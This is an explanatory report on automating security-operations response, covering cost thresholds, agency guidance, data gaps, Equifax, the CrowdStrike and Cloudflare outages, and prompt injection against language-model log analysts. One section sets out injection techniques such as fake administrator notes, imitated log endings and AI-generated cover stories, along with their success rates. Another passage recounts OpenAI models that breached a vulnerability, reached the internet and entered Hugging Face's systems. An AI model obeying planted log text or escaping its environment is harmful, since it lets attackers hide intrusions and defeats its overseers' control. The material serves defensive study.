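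CrowdStrike measured its own cases, and it sells software and services for responding to intrusions quickly. Its customers may not be typical, and it can time only the intrusions it discovers. The 29-minute average is a weak guide to the usual case, because a few slow intruders can raise it. The 27-second figure is the fastest time, from a single intrusion, so it is a poor basis for planning every response.

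The Illinois centre provides one data point from outside the industry. In the 2021 attack, the database server began scanning outside machines two minutes after the intruder got in. Scanning is not the same as breaking into another computer, and one case can't establish an average, but it suggests that very fast attacks are not new.

Suppose an intruder on the directory server is equally likely to move on in any given minute and takes 29 minutes on average to do so. Suppose also that the organisation loses an extra $700,000 if the intruder moves on before anyone acts. The loss B then grows the longer the organisation waits.

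| Wait for a decision | Chance the intruder has moved on | Extra loss (B) | Threshold for isolating the server |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 29% | $204,000 | 66% |
| 1 hour | 87% | $612,000 | 40% |
| 3.5 hours | More than 99% | $700,000 | 36% |

If an alert has a 50% chance of being real, the software should wait for an analyst who can decide within ten minutes, but act alone if the decision would take an hour. The same organisation could therefore require approval during the day and let the software act alone at night. A wrong isolation probably also disrupts less work at night, when fewer people need to log in. The case for automation strengthens mostly over the first hour of waiting, so cutting the wait from three hours to two would barely change it.

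Automatic responses also have delays. Elastic's rule for Office programs runs every five minutes, so a playbook that depends on it could start long after a 27-second breakout. To stop such a fast intruder, software on the computer would have to block the activity without waiting for a central system to search the logs.

### Intrusions by AI agents

AI agents could shorten these times further because they don't have to stop and read the results of each step. The public evidence for 2026 is stronger on what agents can do than on how fast they do it.

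In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an OpenAI test that went beyond its intended environment. OpenAI had given a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, a benchmark task to measure their maximum cyber capability. To find the solution, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in software OpenAI hosted, gained access to the internet, and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

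So AI agents have already carried out a real multi-step intrusion, although no criminal directed it. The agency's account has no timings, so it can't be used to estimate B. CrowdStrike also reports that attackers who use AI increased their activity by 89% in 2025. That broad category includes a Russian group whose malware used a language model to automate reconnaissance and collect documents, and North Korean operatives who used AI-generated personas.

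MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. This was a warning, not a measured result. Agent failures matter here because a defensive agent can repeat a mistake across hundreds of machines before anybody notices.

### How much autonomy to aim for

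Vendors tend to begin their case for automation with speed. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's operations against attackers, argues in the company's release that security teams "must operate faster than the adversary to win". Microsoft, which sells a feature that automatically contains devices and accounts during an attack, recommends full automation for its investigations. Both companies profit when customers automate more, but they could still be right. If an intruder spreads in a few minutes, a team that needs an hour to approve every isolation will often be too late.

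But a faster intruder raises the cost of waiting (B) without changing the cost of a wrong action (C). Even a very fast intruder wouldn't justify cutting off the industrial controller on an alert with a p of 2%. If C is $5 million, B would have to exceed $245 million.

The most useful argument for keeping people involved comes from research on war. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. They divide a decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech summarises as data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means interpreting the data, and judgment means deciding which action best fits one's goals and values. On this view, automation suits decisions with good data and clear goals.

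This matches the cost rule well. A classifier or an agent can estimate p, which is a prediction. C and B depend on what the organisation cares about, such as whether an hour without email is worse than a small risk of theft. People have to decide that, but they can do it months before the alert arrives.

Isolating an office laptop that runs known ransomware is a good candidate for automation, because the evidence is strong and everyone agrees on the goal. If half of the laptop's records are missing, the goal is just as clear, but the data aren't good enough to automate the response. On a hospital server, the evidence of an intruder may be excellent, but doctors and security staff may disagree about whether to disconnect a system that patients depend on.

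Goldfarb and Lindsay stress that good data and clear judgment may be scarce in war. A company can state the cost of an hour of downtime more easily than a general can state the value of capturing a hill, so I expect more security decisions than military ones to meet these two conditions for automation. But attackers in both settings try to corrupt the data, so a decision can stop being suitable for automation without anyone noticing.

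The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) rejects full autonomy as an aim. The agency wants AI to support defenders, not replace human judgment, and wants people to remain accountable for the results. It cites risks such as false outputs, manipulation by attackers and overreliance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the same agency, goes further, saying that a SOAR platform will "never replace human incident responders". That is a strong prediction for a field changing this fast, and the centre gives no evidence for it. Accountability matters whether or not the prediction is right, because an organisation still needs someone to answer for a shutdown even if software makes fewer mistakes than people.

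In practice, the two camps are closer than their slogans, and they disagree mainly about which decisions are high-impact enough to need human oversight. The Australian Signals Directorate itself expects AI to run several playbooks in parallel "at machine speed" when many incidents happen at once, with humans overseeing the high-impact decisions.

### What governments recommend

Official advice has moved towards automating a limited set of actions. In its May 2025 guidance on SIEM and SOAR platforms, the Australian Cyber Security Centre gives quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials as examples of automated responses. It recommends that people outside the security team help choose them. Developers may know that a response would break an in-house product, and lawyers may know that an interruption would have regulatory consequences. These people can correct an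 estimate of C in the cost rule.

A year later, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend classifying an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve any action where an error would be serious, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.

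In one of their scenarios, an agent installs software updates and has permission to write to files across the organisation's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it does both and destroys evidence, even though the insider was not among the staff who were supposed to have that power. Removing the agent's permission to delete logs would have prevented this, but a threshold on p would not, because the agent was never judging whether a machine was compromised.

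The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. This follows from Goldfarb and Lindsay's division, since an agent that can classify actions as low-impact could use that classification to skip approval. The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. That may add little protection if the agents use the same model and data, because they could all make the same mistake, just as two related detectors can.

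Taken literally, "low-risk and non-sensitive" would rule out most security work by agents, because security logs are sensitive and containment always carries some risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on cyber defence, published in the same month, is more permissive. It would let AI act autonomously if the actions are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. But it also calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", which include isolating a laptop. The two instructions conflict unless approval in advance counts as human approval. The sensible reading is that a person can approve a type of action beforehand, with limits on when the software may use it. Actions that could do serious harm would still need case-by-case approval.

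The Australian Signals Directorate repeated the more permissive formula in July 2026. In *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, it recommends automated triage and responses for internet-facing services, again if the responses are preapproved, narrow and reversible. It also asks boards to accept a greater risk that urgent patching will make these services briefly unavailable. A board that agrees has in effect lowered C for short interruptions, and the same decision could guide automatic containment. This seems a better way to set C than leaving each analyst to guess how much downtime the board would tolerate.

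The *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025, NIST IR 8596), from the US standards agency NIST, is still a preliminary draft. It covers both the risks of AI systems and the use of AI for defence. Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cyber AI Profiles*, an analysis published by a law firm, say the draft emphasises human oversight of AI-mediated actions. They recommend guardrails and human-in-the-loop controls for AI-assisted tools.

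NIST discussed the preliminary draft at a workshop in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists governance, consistent terminology and opportunities for AI-enabled defence among the themes. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026. Its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, records working sessions in April and May 2026 and lists the comments as under review ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI). Organisations can borrow ideas from the preliminary draft but shouldn't treat it as a settled standard.

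None of these documents gives a numerical threshold, which is reasonable because the agencies can't know what an hour of downtime costs a particular company. Without a threshold, two organisations could follow the same advice and automate quite different responses.

### Choosing actions one by one

An organisation should decide whether to automate a response separately for each action and type of target, rather than choose one level of autonomy for the whole SOC. Four properties matter most: how easily staff can reverse the action, how many people or systems it affects, how much harm a delay would do, and how strong the evidence is likely to be. The first two largely determine C, and the third determines B.

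Reversibility lowers C only if someone is available to reverse the action. The help desk can easily reconnect an isolated laptop during opening hours, but a salesperson whose laptop is isolated abroad on a Saturday could lose two days of work. Some effects also remain after the action is reversed. Staff can re-enable a service account in seconds, but they can't recover the orders that failed while it was disabled.

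Splitting a response into steps often helps. Once software has isolated a compromised laptop, the attacker can't use it to reach other machines, so wiping it is much less urgent. An analyst can first preserve the evidence and check for unsaved work. For recovery, the Australian Signals Directorate similarly accepts automated steps but wants human approval for destructive or irreversible ones, such as rolling back data.

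The cost rule and the agencies' criteria suggest roughly the following for common actions. "Automatic" assumes that the evidence meets the organisation's threshold and that staff can see and reverse what the software has done. Actions that need approval also need someone on call to give it, because a request left in a queue until morning provides no protection in the meantime.

| Action | Reversibility | Scope | Urgency | Suggested human involvement |
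|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up files, addresses and related alerts | Nothing to reverse | One alert | Low | None |
| Make a user sign in again | Easy | One user | High | Automatic |
| Quarantine a file that matches known malware | Easy, unless a critical program needs the file | One file on one computer | High | Automatic on laptops; approval for system files and critical servers |
| End a suspicious process | Staff can restart it, but unsaved work is lost | One program | High | Automatic on laptops; approval on critical servers |
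| Isolate an ordinary laptop | Easy if the help desk is available | One user | High | Automatic, with a cap on the number and quick review |
| Block an outside internet address | Easy | Whole organisation, if others use the address | Medium to high | Automatic for a limited time; approval for addresses that important services share |
| Disable an ordinary user's account | Easy, but the user can't work meanwhile | One user, across many systems | High | Automatic on strong evidence, with quick review |
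| Disable an administrator or service account | Easy to re-enable, but dependent systems may fail | Many systems | High | Approval, unless the owner has agreed to automatic action in advance |
| Isolate a directory server | Staff can reconnect it, but lost working time is gone | Whole organisation | High | Approval from someone on call; narrower blocks can be automatic |
| Disconnect an industrial controller | Uncertain, as machinery may not restart safely | A production line or plant | Depends on the physical process | Approval, together with the plant's operators |
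| Reset every user's password | Not practical to reverse | Whole organisation | Medium to high | Approval from a senior manager |
| Wipe and rebuild a computer | Irreversible without a good backup | One computer | Low once isolated | Approval after preserving evidence |
| Delete logs | Irreversible | Any investigation that needs them | Low | Approval every time |

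## When the data are missing or planted by an attacker

A detector can apply its rules correctly and still be wrong, because some records never reach it and attackers write some of those that do. Either problem distorts the estimate of p, the probability that an attacker has compromised the target, so even a carefully chosen threshold for automatic action leads to the wrong decision.

### Finding nothing and seeing nothing

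When software searches for logins by a suspicious account and gets an empty list, the account may not have logged in, or the search may have had no access to the records that would show a login, and the list alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an organisation with 12 directory servers, only 10 of which send their logs to the SIEM. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder is using the account, and that a search of all 12 servers' logs would find 90% of such intruders. An empty result then lowers the chance to about 1.1%. A search of only the 10 servers finds 75% of intruders if they are equally likely to log in through any of the 12, and an empty result then leaves a chance of about 2.7%. But an intruder who knows which two servers send no logs can choose to log in only through those. The search then finds nothing whether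 or not the intruder is there, so the chance stays at 10%.

A team that lets software close alerts when p falls below 2% should therefore let it close the alert in the first case but not in the other two. The software can't distinguish the three cases if it receives only the words "no results".

Some gaps in the data are deliberate. The centre accepts that an organisation may, after a risk assessment, collect logs from only some of its desktop computers. Those logs can be enough to notice malware that has spread widely, but a search that finds nothing is no evidence that a desktop outside the sample is clean.

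How many logs a source produces is a poor guide to how much its loss would matter. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. One detector found 72% of attacks with all the logs, but only 28% without the records of what programs do while running. Removing the performance and monitoring logs, which made up 14% of all records, made no measurable difference. Losing the device inventory, which links each laptop to its owner, raised false positives by 64%. These figures come from a simulated company whose logs were otherwise complete, so another organisation would have to repeat the test on its own sources.

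### Equifax in 2017

Attackers spent 76 days inside the US credit reporting company Equifax, from 13 May to 29 July 2017. They took personal data on 148 million people, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018). Equifax had a device for inspecting network traffic, but it could not read the traffic the attackers used.

The attackers got in through a website where people dispute errors in their credit records. Traffic to and from the site was encrypted, so the device had to decrypt it before security tools could check it for attacks. The device needed a valid digital certificate (an electronic credential that identifies a server) to do this, but the certificate had expired. According to the House Oversight Committee, the device's default setting let the traffic through anyway, and the security tools couldn't analyse it because it was still encrypted.

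GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes what the attackers did undetected. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to get from the site's three databases into 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries and sent the results out in small pieces over encrypted connections.

The official accounts disagree about how long the device had been unable to inspect encrypted traffic. GAO says the certificate expired about ten months before the breach, or around July 2016. The House Oversight Committee's summary, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), gives 19 months, and its full report dates the expiry to 31 January 2016, 18 months before the discovery. Part of the difference is that GAO counts to the start of the breach and the committee to its end, but adding the two and a half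 months of the intrusion to GAO's figure still gives only about a year. The committee's exact date seems the better evidence, since GAO relied on information from Equifax and its consultant without independently verifying it. On either account, nobody was inspecting the encrypted traffic at any point during the attack.

On 29 July an administrator doing routine checks replaced the certificate. Inspection restarted, and the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion, such as system commands running in abnormal ways. Equifax blocked several internet addresses that day and took the site offline the next day after seeing more suspicious activity.

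That quick discovery suggests that the inspection tools worked and had only lacked readable data. Security Boulevard's *Equifax Data Breach Could Have Been Entirely Preventable* (2018) reports the committee staff's conclusion that, with a valid certificate, Equifax could have seen the suspicious traffic much earlier and perhaps prevented the breach. Earlier discovery is very likely, but prevention is less certain because someone would have had to act on the alert, and Target's staff did not act on theirs.

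Empty results misled Equifax at other stages too. After the vulnerability in the website's software became public in March, the company scanned its network for it, but the scan missed it on that site. After the breach, investigators wrongly concluded that one of the attackers' queries had returned no data, when it had exposed about 2.5 million more people.

Some staff already knew about the blind spot. According to an entry of 20 January 2017 in Equifax's vulnerability list, quoted by Security Boulevard, devices were missing certificates, which limited the company's view of web attacks. More than 300 certificates had expired, 79 of them on systems that monitored business-critical domains. But the warning was in a tracker, and an analyst who searched for alerts about the website would have found none and had no reason to doubt the result.

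Logs on the affected systems did record the attackers' commands, and the attackers had not erased the logs. GAO notes that 9,000 queries was far more than normal operations would need. Counting queries per hour might have exposed the attack without decrypting the traffic.

### Broken parsers and late records

Logs can also arrive in a form the detector can't use. A parser is software that splits each log line into fields, such as the user, the address and the outcome. Suppose a firewall update renames the field "action" to "result". The parser now leaves "action" empty, and a rule that looks for "action = denied" stops matching. The firewall still sends its usual number of records, so a check that only counts them misses the failure. The signs are a field that is suddenly empty, or a rule that used to match several times a day and has stopped.

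The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends sending logs to a separate repository first and letting the SIEM read from there, partly because processing can damage records. With the originals intact, a team that repairs its parser can rerun the rules on the missed period. The organisation pays for the extra storage, and the team still learns of any attack late.

Records may also reach the SIEM too late for the rule that needs them. Suppose a rule runs every five minutes, covers the last nine minutes and selects records by when the activity happened. It always catches a record that arrives up to four minutes late, may catch one that arrives four to nine minutes late, depending on when the rule next runs, and never catches one that arrives later than that. An analyst who searches the next day will find the missed record, but no alert will have fired. Selecting records by arrival time solves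 this for rules that need only one event. A rule that needs two events close together can still fail if one of them is late.

Overload is one cause of delay. In Canale's simulation, detectors that kept every record during busy periods fell hours behind, and those that dropped records missed attacks in proportion to how much they dropped. Dropping only the performance and monitoring logs preserved detection, so it helps to decide before an overload which records to drop.

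### Checking what the detector can see

A heartbeat is a small message that a log source sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. If the messages stop, the SIEM raises an alert. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to have a process for noticing when systems stop producing logs, though it doesn't prescribe heartbeats.

Heartbeat checks are easy to use on servers, which should always be on, but less practical on laptops. If a company has 5,000 laptops and 10% are switched off on an ordinary day, a check that flags every silent laptop would raise 500 alerts. It is better to alert only when another source, such as the email system, shows that someone is using the laptop while its sensor is silent. Intruders sometimes switch sensors off, so an alert like this is worth a quick look, although a faulty vendor update can cause the same alert on thousands of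 machines at once.

A test event would have helped Equifax. Once an hour, software could send a harmless, recognisable pattern through an encrypted connection and warn the team if no alert followed. A heartbeat would probably not have helped, because the device was running and passing traffic. Test events would also reveal a broken parser or a long delay. Someone has to build and maintain a test for each important source, and the SOC has to keep the test alerts out of its normal queue. If the filtering rule is too loose, an attacker who learns the pattern can use it to keep alerts about the attack out of the queue too.

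The team should also show data coverage beside each verdict. For example, "no suspicious logins" could become "no suspicious logins on 10 of 12 directory servers; newest record three minutes old; two servers not collected". The software then needs a third possible verdict, "could not tell", which must not close the alert. Language-model agents also have to choose between these verdicts when a search returns nothing. The design proposed in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) starts another round of investigation when evidence is missing.

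This check creates more work for analysts. If 5% of the 13,764 daily alerts left after blocking at the Illinois centre lacked a necessary data source, software would leave them about 690 more alerts a day. A team can reduce that number by listing the sources that matter for each type of alert, so that a missing printer log doesn't delay a decision about a login. It can also collect more logs, but most SIEM vendors charge by volume. For an organisation of 400 to 2,000 staff, the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests planning for at least 250 GB of logs and ideally 600 GB.

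Coverage figures are only as accurate as the organisation's list of systems. If the list omits a thirteenth directory server, a display of "12 of 12" is wrong and makes the verdict look better supported than it is.

### Files that look harmless

Complete data can still mislead, because attackers choose some of it. An attacker may be unable to remove the malicious part of a program, but can add material that resembles the harmless software used to train a malware detector.

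In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber reported that they had got most of their malware samples past Cylance's machine-learning antivirus product by adding text from a video game, without changing the malicious code. The product treated the harmless-looking text as evidence that the whole file was harmless, which is reasonable only if nobody is trying to disguise the file.

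Current detectors vary widely in how well they catch altered malware. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automated tools to alter tens of thousands of real Windows malware files. They tested the altered files first against EMBER, a widely used research classifier trained on files from 2018. Of the files EMBER had originally detected, 98% in one collection and 92% in the other got past it after alteration. Even before alteration, EMBER had detected only 42% of the files in the first collection.

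The 2024 version of EMBER detected 98% of those unaltered files, and the tools had much less success against it. Most of ten leading antivirus products also resisted the altered files well, but several lesser-known products missed many of them. Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered malware still worked. They also tested the commercial products through VirusTotal, an online scanning service, where products may run without some of the protections that customers get. Both limitations probably make evasion look easier than it is.

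Canale tested a different classifier, MalConv, and found that adding random or harmless content fooled it at most 1% of the time. Content optimised with full access to the model fooled it on up to 16.8% of files. So the simple version of the 2019 trick doesn't work on every learned detector, but a buyer can't assume a particular product resists it.

Attackers can also tamper with the examples a detector learns from. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware labelled "harmless" to a classifier's training data. When these files made up 0.5% of the data, the share of altered malware that evaded the classifier rose from 26% to 93%. A SOC that retrains on its own past verdicts could cause the same problem, because every altered file that an analyst wrongly clears becomes a mislabelled training example. Baselines of normal activity have the same weakness. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns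 that if an intruder is already present when a team sets its baseline, the team may accept the intruder's activity as normal.

A sign of the failure would be a file that gets a low malware score and then does something suspicious, such as reading stored passwords. Checking a record of the program's behaviour, from EDR or a sandbox, would therefore help detect it. A low malware score should never be a reason to close an alert that the program's behaviour raised.

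Sandboxing every file is impractical, so teams usually let a quick classifier decide which files to send. The sandbox's workload can still rise sharply. At one setting, MalConv sent 0.09% of harmless files to the sandbox when they were built with programming tools represented in its training data, but 29.9% when they were built with other tools. Sandboxes also miss malware that waits before acting, and EDR records a program's behaviour only after it has started.

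### Provoking a block

Attackers can trigger account locks and address blocks as well as laptop isolations. A rule that locks an account after ten wrong passwords is based on the assumption that whoever enters them is trying to get in. But an attacker who knows only an employee's username can lock the employee out by deliberately entering ten wrong passwords.

Blocking internet addresses raises a similar problem. Every internet message carries a sender's address, but an attacker can forge the address on a one-way message and make suspicious traffic appear to come from a customer or supplier. Forgery is much harder when the two sides must exchange messages, as they do to load a web page, because the replies go to the real owner of the address.

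An attacker can also send genuine traffic through someone else's computer. GAO says attackers commonly hide their origin this way and that attempts to trace them often produce misleading information. Software that blocks that computer's address also blocks its owner and everyone who shares the connection, which could be thousands of people on a university network.

This failure would probably look like a success on the security dashboard, because the count of blocked "attacks" would rise. Better signs are a burst of help desk calls from people whose accounts show nothing else unusual, and a sudden run of blocks on addresses with a long history of ordinary use. It is often hard to tell whether someone intended the disruption, because ordinary password guessing also locks accounts.

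A list of addresses that software may never block helps prevent the most damaging blocks. It would normally include the organisation's own directory servers, its payment processor and the addresses administrators would use to reverse a bad block. However, a real attack from a listed address continues until a person acts, so analysts should review alerts about these addresses first. Each entry also needs an owner and a review date, because a supplier may give up an address and its next user would still be exempt.

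The list can't protect ordinary customers and staff, because the software must still be able to block most addresses. For them, the team can make each block narrower and shorter. It can also require a completed two-way connection before blocking an address, which rules out most forged addresses but lets one-way attacks through for longer. For logins, it can block only the suspicious address from an account, so the employee can still log in from elsewhere. An attacker can get around that limit by spreading password guesses over many addresses.

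Asking for a second proof of identity is usually better than locking the account, because it delays the real employee by seconds instead of a morning. But an attacker who has the password can trigger repeated requests on the employee's phone, and the employee may eventually approve one by mistake.

### Text that a language model reads as instructions

Attackers write much of what appears in security logs. If someone tries to log in with an invented username, the system records that username exactly as typed. Logs also record the names of web pages attackers request, the commands they run and the headers of the emails they send. An older detector matches this text against patterns. A language model may treat some of it as an instruction, because its real instructions and the log reach it as the same kind of text. Planting text that a model may take as an instruction is called prompt injection.

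Pandey and Bhujang tested this in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now old. They gave it artificial logs, 120 of them malicious in each test, and added text meant to make the model dismiss the attack. Orders to ignore previous instructions never worked when the model had to classify a log. Text that posed as a note from a security administrator worked well, as did text that imitated the end of the log and then a verdict that the log was harmless.

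| Defence | False administrator's note, when classifying | Imitated end of log, when summarising | Average over all attacks and tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 68% | 96% | 27% |
| Label log fields as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17% |
| Labels, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 22% | 27% | 13% |
| Labels, plus a fixed set of allowed answers | 33% | 38% | 12% |

Labelling the fields, which separates data from instructions, helped a lot against the false note but much less with summaries. Restricting the answers gave the lowest average attack success rate, but the false note succeeded more often than with labels alone, and the gap is too large to be chance. A team that picks a defence by its average could therefore become more vulnerable to the attack it is most likely to face.

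Failures in summaries are hard to notice because the model left the attack out or described it mildly, and almost never called it harmless outright. A monitor that looks for the word "benign" would have missed nearly every case.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, report higher rates. Across three commercial models without special defences, planted text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Splitting the text over several log entries got it past filters that examine one entry at a time, and it still worked 76.4% of the time. Layered defences reduced the success rate to 8.4%. Some of the planted text was meant to create false alarms, so if an agent can block accounts, attackers have another way to provoke a block.

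Canale's results with newer models were quite different. Fixed, instruction-like text caused Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to close one attack and Gemini 4 to close none. The tests differ in their tasks, models and definitions of success, so the difference in results doesn't prove that newer models have solved the problem. Canale also found another method that worked better than fixed text.

A second language model generated plausible cover stories for the attacker's activity, such as approved emergency maintenance, and placed them in fields the attacker controls. Its only feedback was whether the alert closed, and it could then try again. Flash-Lite wrongly closed alerts for 19 of 46 attacks without any planted text, and cover stories led it to close 15 of the other 27 within eight attempts. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 without planted text and another 4 after one cover story, but no more within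 four attempts.

Telling the model to treat log fields as data can't protect it from a planted cover story, because a cover story is false data rather than an instruction. The model's own errors mattered at least as much as the planted text, so a team that fixed only prompt injection would still fail to stop many attacks.

Strict defences may also make a model discard evidence, because text in a log that addresses an AI analyst is a strong sign of an attack and the model learns to ignore it. University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) describes tests of 48 combinations of models and defences on tasks like translation and editing. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, resisted planted instructions 47.8% of the time and kept 96.5% of the content its task needed. With one published defence, it resisted them 99.3% of the time but kept only 71.0% of the content.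 Further training recovered much of the lost content in one experiment, so the trade-off may shrink. None of these tasks used security logs.

### Evidence the attacker did not write

The best way to check a cover story is to look for confirmation somewhere the attacker can't write. If a log entry says a command was part of approved maintenance, software can look for the approval in the change-management system and check that it names the same machine and time. If an email says the finance director authorised it, a call to a known number would settle it, whereas the director's calendar proves little. Pandey and Bhujang recommend keeping track of who controls each field, and making the model cite the fields that support any verdict that an event is harmless. If the attacker could have filled all of those fields, the verdict should go to an analyst.

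Canale tested a version of this in a complete system. It spread the evidence of each attack over the accounts, devices and services involved, each of which could raise its own alert. The simulated attacker used cover stories to try to hide seven attacks. Gemini 4 twice closed the alert that the cover story targeted, but both times another alert remained that the attacker couldn't influence. With only seven attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about a third.

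Linking related accounts and machines also produces extra alerts. Analysts had 4.3 case files to open for each attack detected, compared with 2.2 without linking. In a separate comparison, linking raised false positives from 11 to 19 a day. Looking up approvals also depends on staff recording their work promptly. If an engineer repairs a server at 3 a.m. and files the paperwork at 9, the engineer will look like an intruder until then.

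If an agent can act as well as reach verdicts, the team should also restrict what it can do. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to agents assigned to fix faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the commands exactly as written, while Llama 3.3 70B did so 86.2% of the time. An instruction not to carry out fixes cut this rate to zero for most models, but only to 30.0% for Llama. Removing the agent's permission to run commands would have stopped all of them, but a person or a fixed playbook would then have had to make the repairs.

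Two sources don't corroborate each other if both draw on the same log. An intruder who has taken over an administrator's account may be able to create both a cover story and the maintenance approval that seems to confirm it, so the most valuable confirmation comes from systems that the suspected account can't change.

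## When a faulty update makes the defence cause the outage

Security tools rely on logs and on rules, settings and data files from their vendors. Some vendors change what they supply many times a day. A tool that thoroughly inspects a stranger's email attachment may load a file from its own vendor with few checks. If that file is faulty, the tool can crash the computers it runs on or delete something they need, without any attacker involved.

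In an early case, in April 2010, a McAfee antivirus update wrongly flagged svchost.exe, a file Windows XP needs to run, as a virus. The software quarantined the file, and many computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare have published detailed reports on their more recent failures. Microsoft explained much less about the 2026 Defender incident, so the facts about it come mostly from users' logs, the press and the company whose certificates Defender removed.

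### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's EDR product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each computer. Before the incident, CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It tested new versions at length and released them in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for, which it treated as configuration data and did not release in stages. It sent these out 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, a report on the company's testimony to Congress.

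In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange messages. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in this feature. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

Nobody noticed for almost five months, because no pattern had used the 21st field. The automated tests always put a wildcard in that field, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to read a value for it. The first four patterns CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, didn't use the field either.

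On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had passed both after comparing them with the definition, which listed 21 fields. The definition was wrong about the sensor, so comparing patterns with it could not have exposed the problem. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the decision to release them to the stress test in March, trust in the validator and the success of the earlier patterns.

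When the sensor tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20, it read past the end of the list, into memory it should not have accessed. Checking the length of the list would have prevented this, but the code did not do so. Such a mistake usually crashes only the program that makes it, but part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it crashes the whole computer. That part also loads early during startup, to catch malware that does the same, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

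CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that it hit 8.5 million devices, an average of about 109,000 a minute (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). Although these were fewer than 1% of Windows machines, the crash disrupted air travel, health care and business around the world, presumably because so many large organisations ran Falcon on their most critical machines.

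Recovery took much longer than 78 minutes. Some machines kept crashing before they could download the corrected file, and CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a workaround for these. Staff had to apply it by hand on every computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

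CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its pre-update level on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, when the remaining gap was within normal weekly variation. Both figures include sensors on machines that never crashed, so the 97% doesn't mean that staff had repaired 97% of the broken machines by 24 July.

CrowdStrike has since added the missing length check and corrected the number of fields. Its tests now put a specific value in every field. It also tests every new pattern before release, whereas it had relied on testing the first of each type. It now releases patterns in stages and lets customers decide where and when to install them.

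### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. The model needs a file listing its features, which are the traits of a request that it uses to make the prediction. Cloudflare's systems rebuild this file every five minutes and send it to every machine on the network.

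On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies the file. According to Cloudflare (2025), the change was meant to make queries more secure and reliable, and it let users see details of a second set of tables. The query that builds the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name but did not specify the database. After the change, it returned the same columns from both sets of tables, which filled the file with duplicates.

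The software that reads the file could accept at most 200 features, because it reserves memory for them in advance. Cloudflare had been using about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. (Doubling 60 gives only 120, and in its account Cloudflare doesn't explain the rest of the increase.) The code had no instructions for a file that was too long, so it stopped with an error. On Cloudflare's newer system, this also stopped the traffic that depended on the bot detector, and visitors to customers' websites saw an error page.

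A limit of this kind is sensible because it keeps one component from using up a machine's memory. Cloudflare's mistake was in how its software handled a file that exceeded the limit. The software could have rejected the file and kept using the one from five minutes earlier.

Staff at first suspected an attack, with some reason. The network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal fault. This happened because engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually across the database, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. Cloudflare's status page also went down by coincidence, and because it runs on another company's systems, it looked as if someone was attacking both. There had also been a series of very large traffic-flooding attacks.

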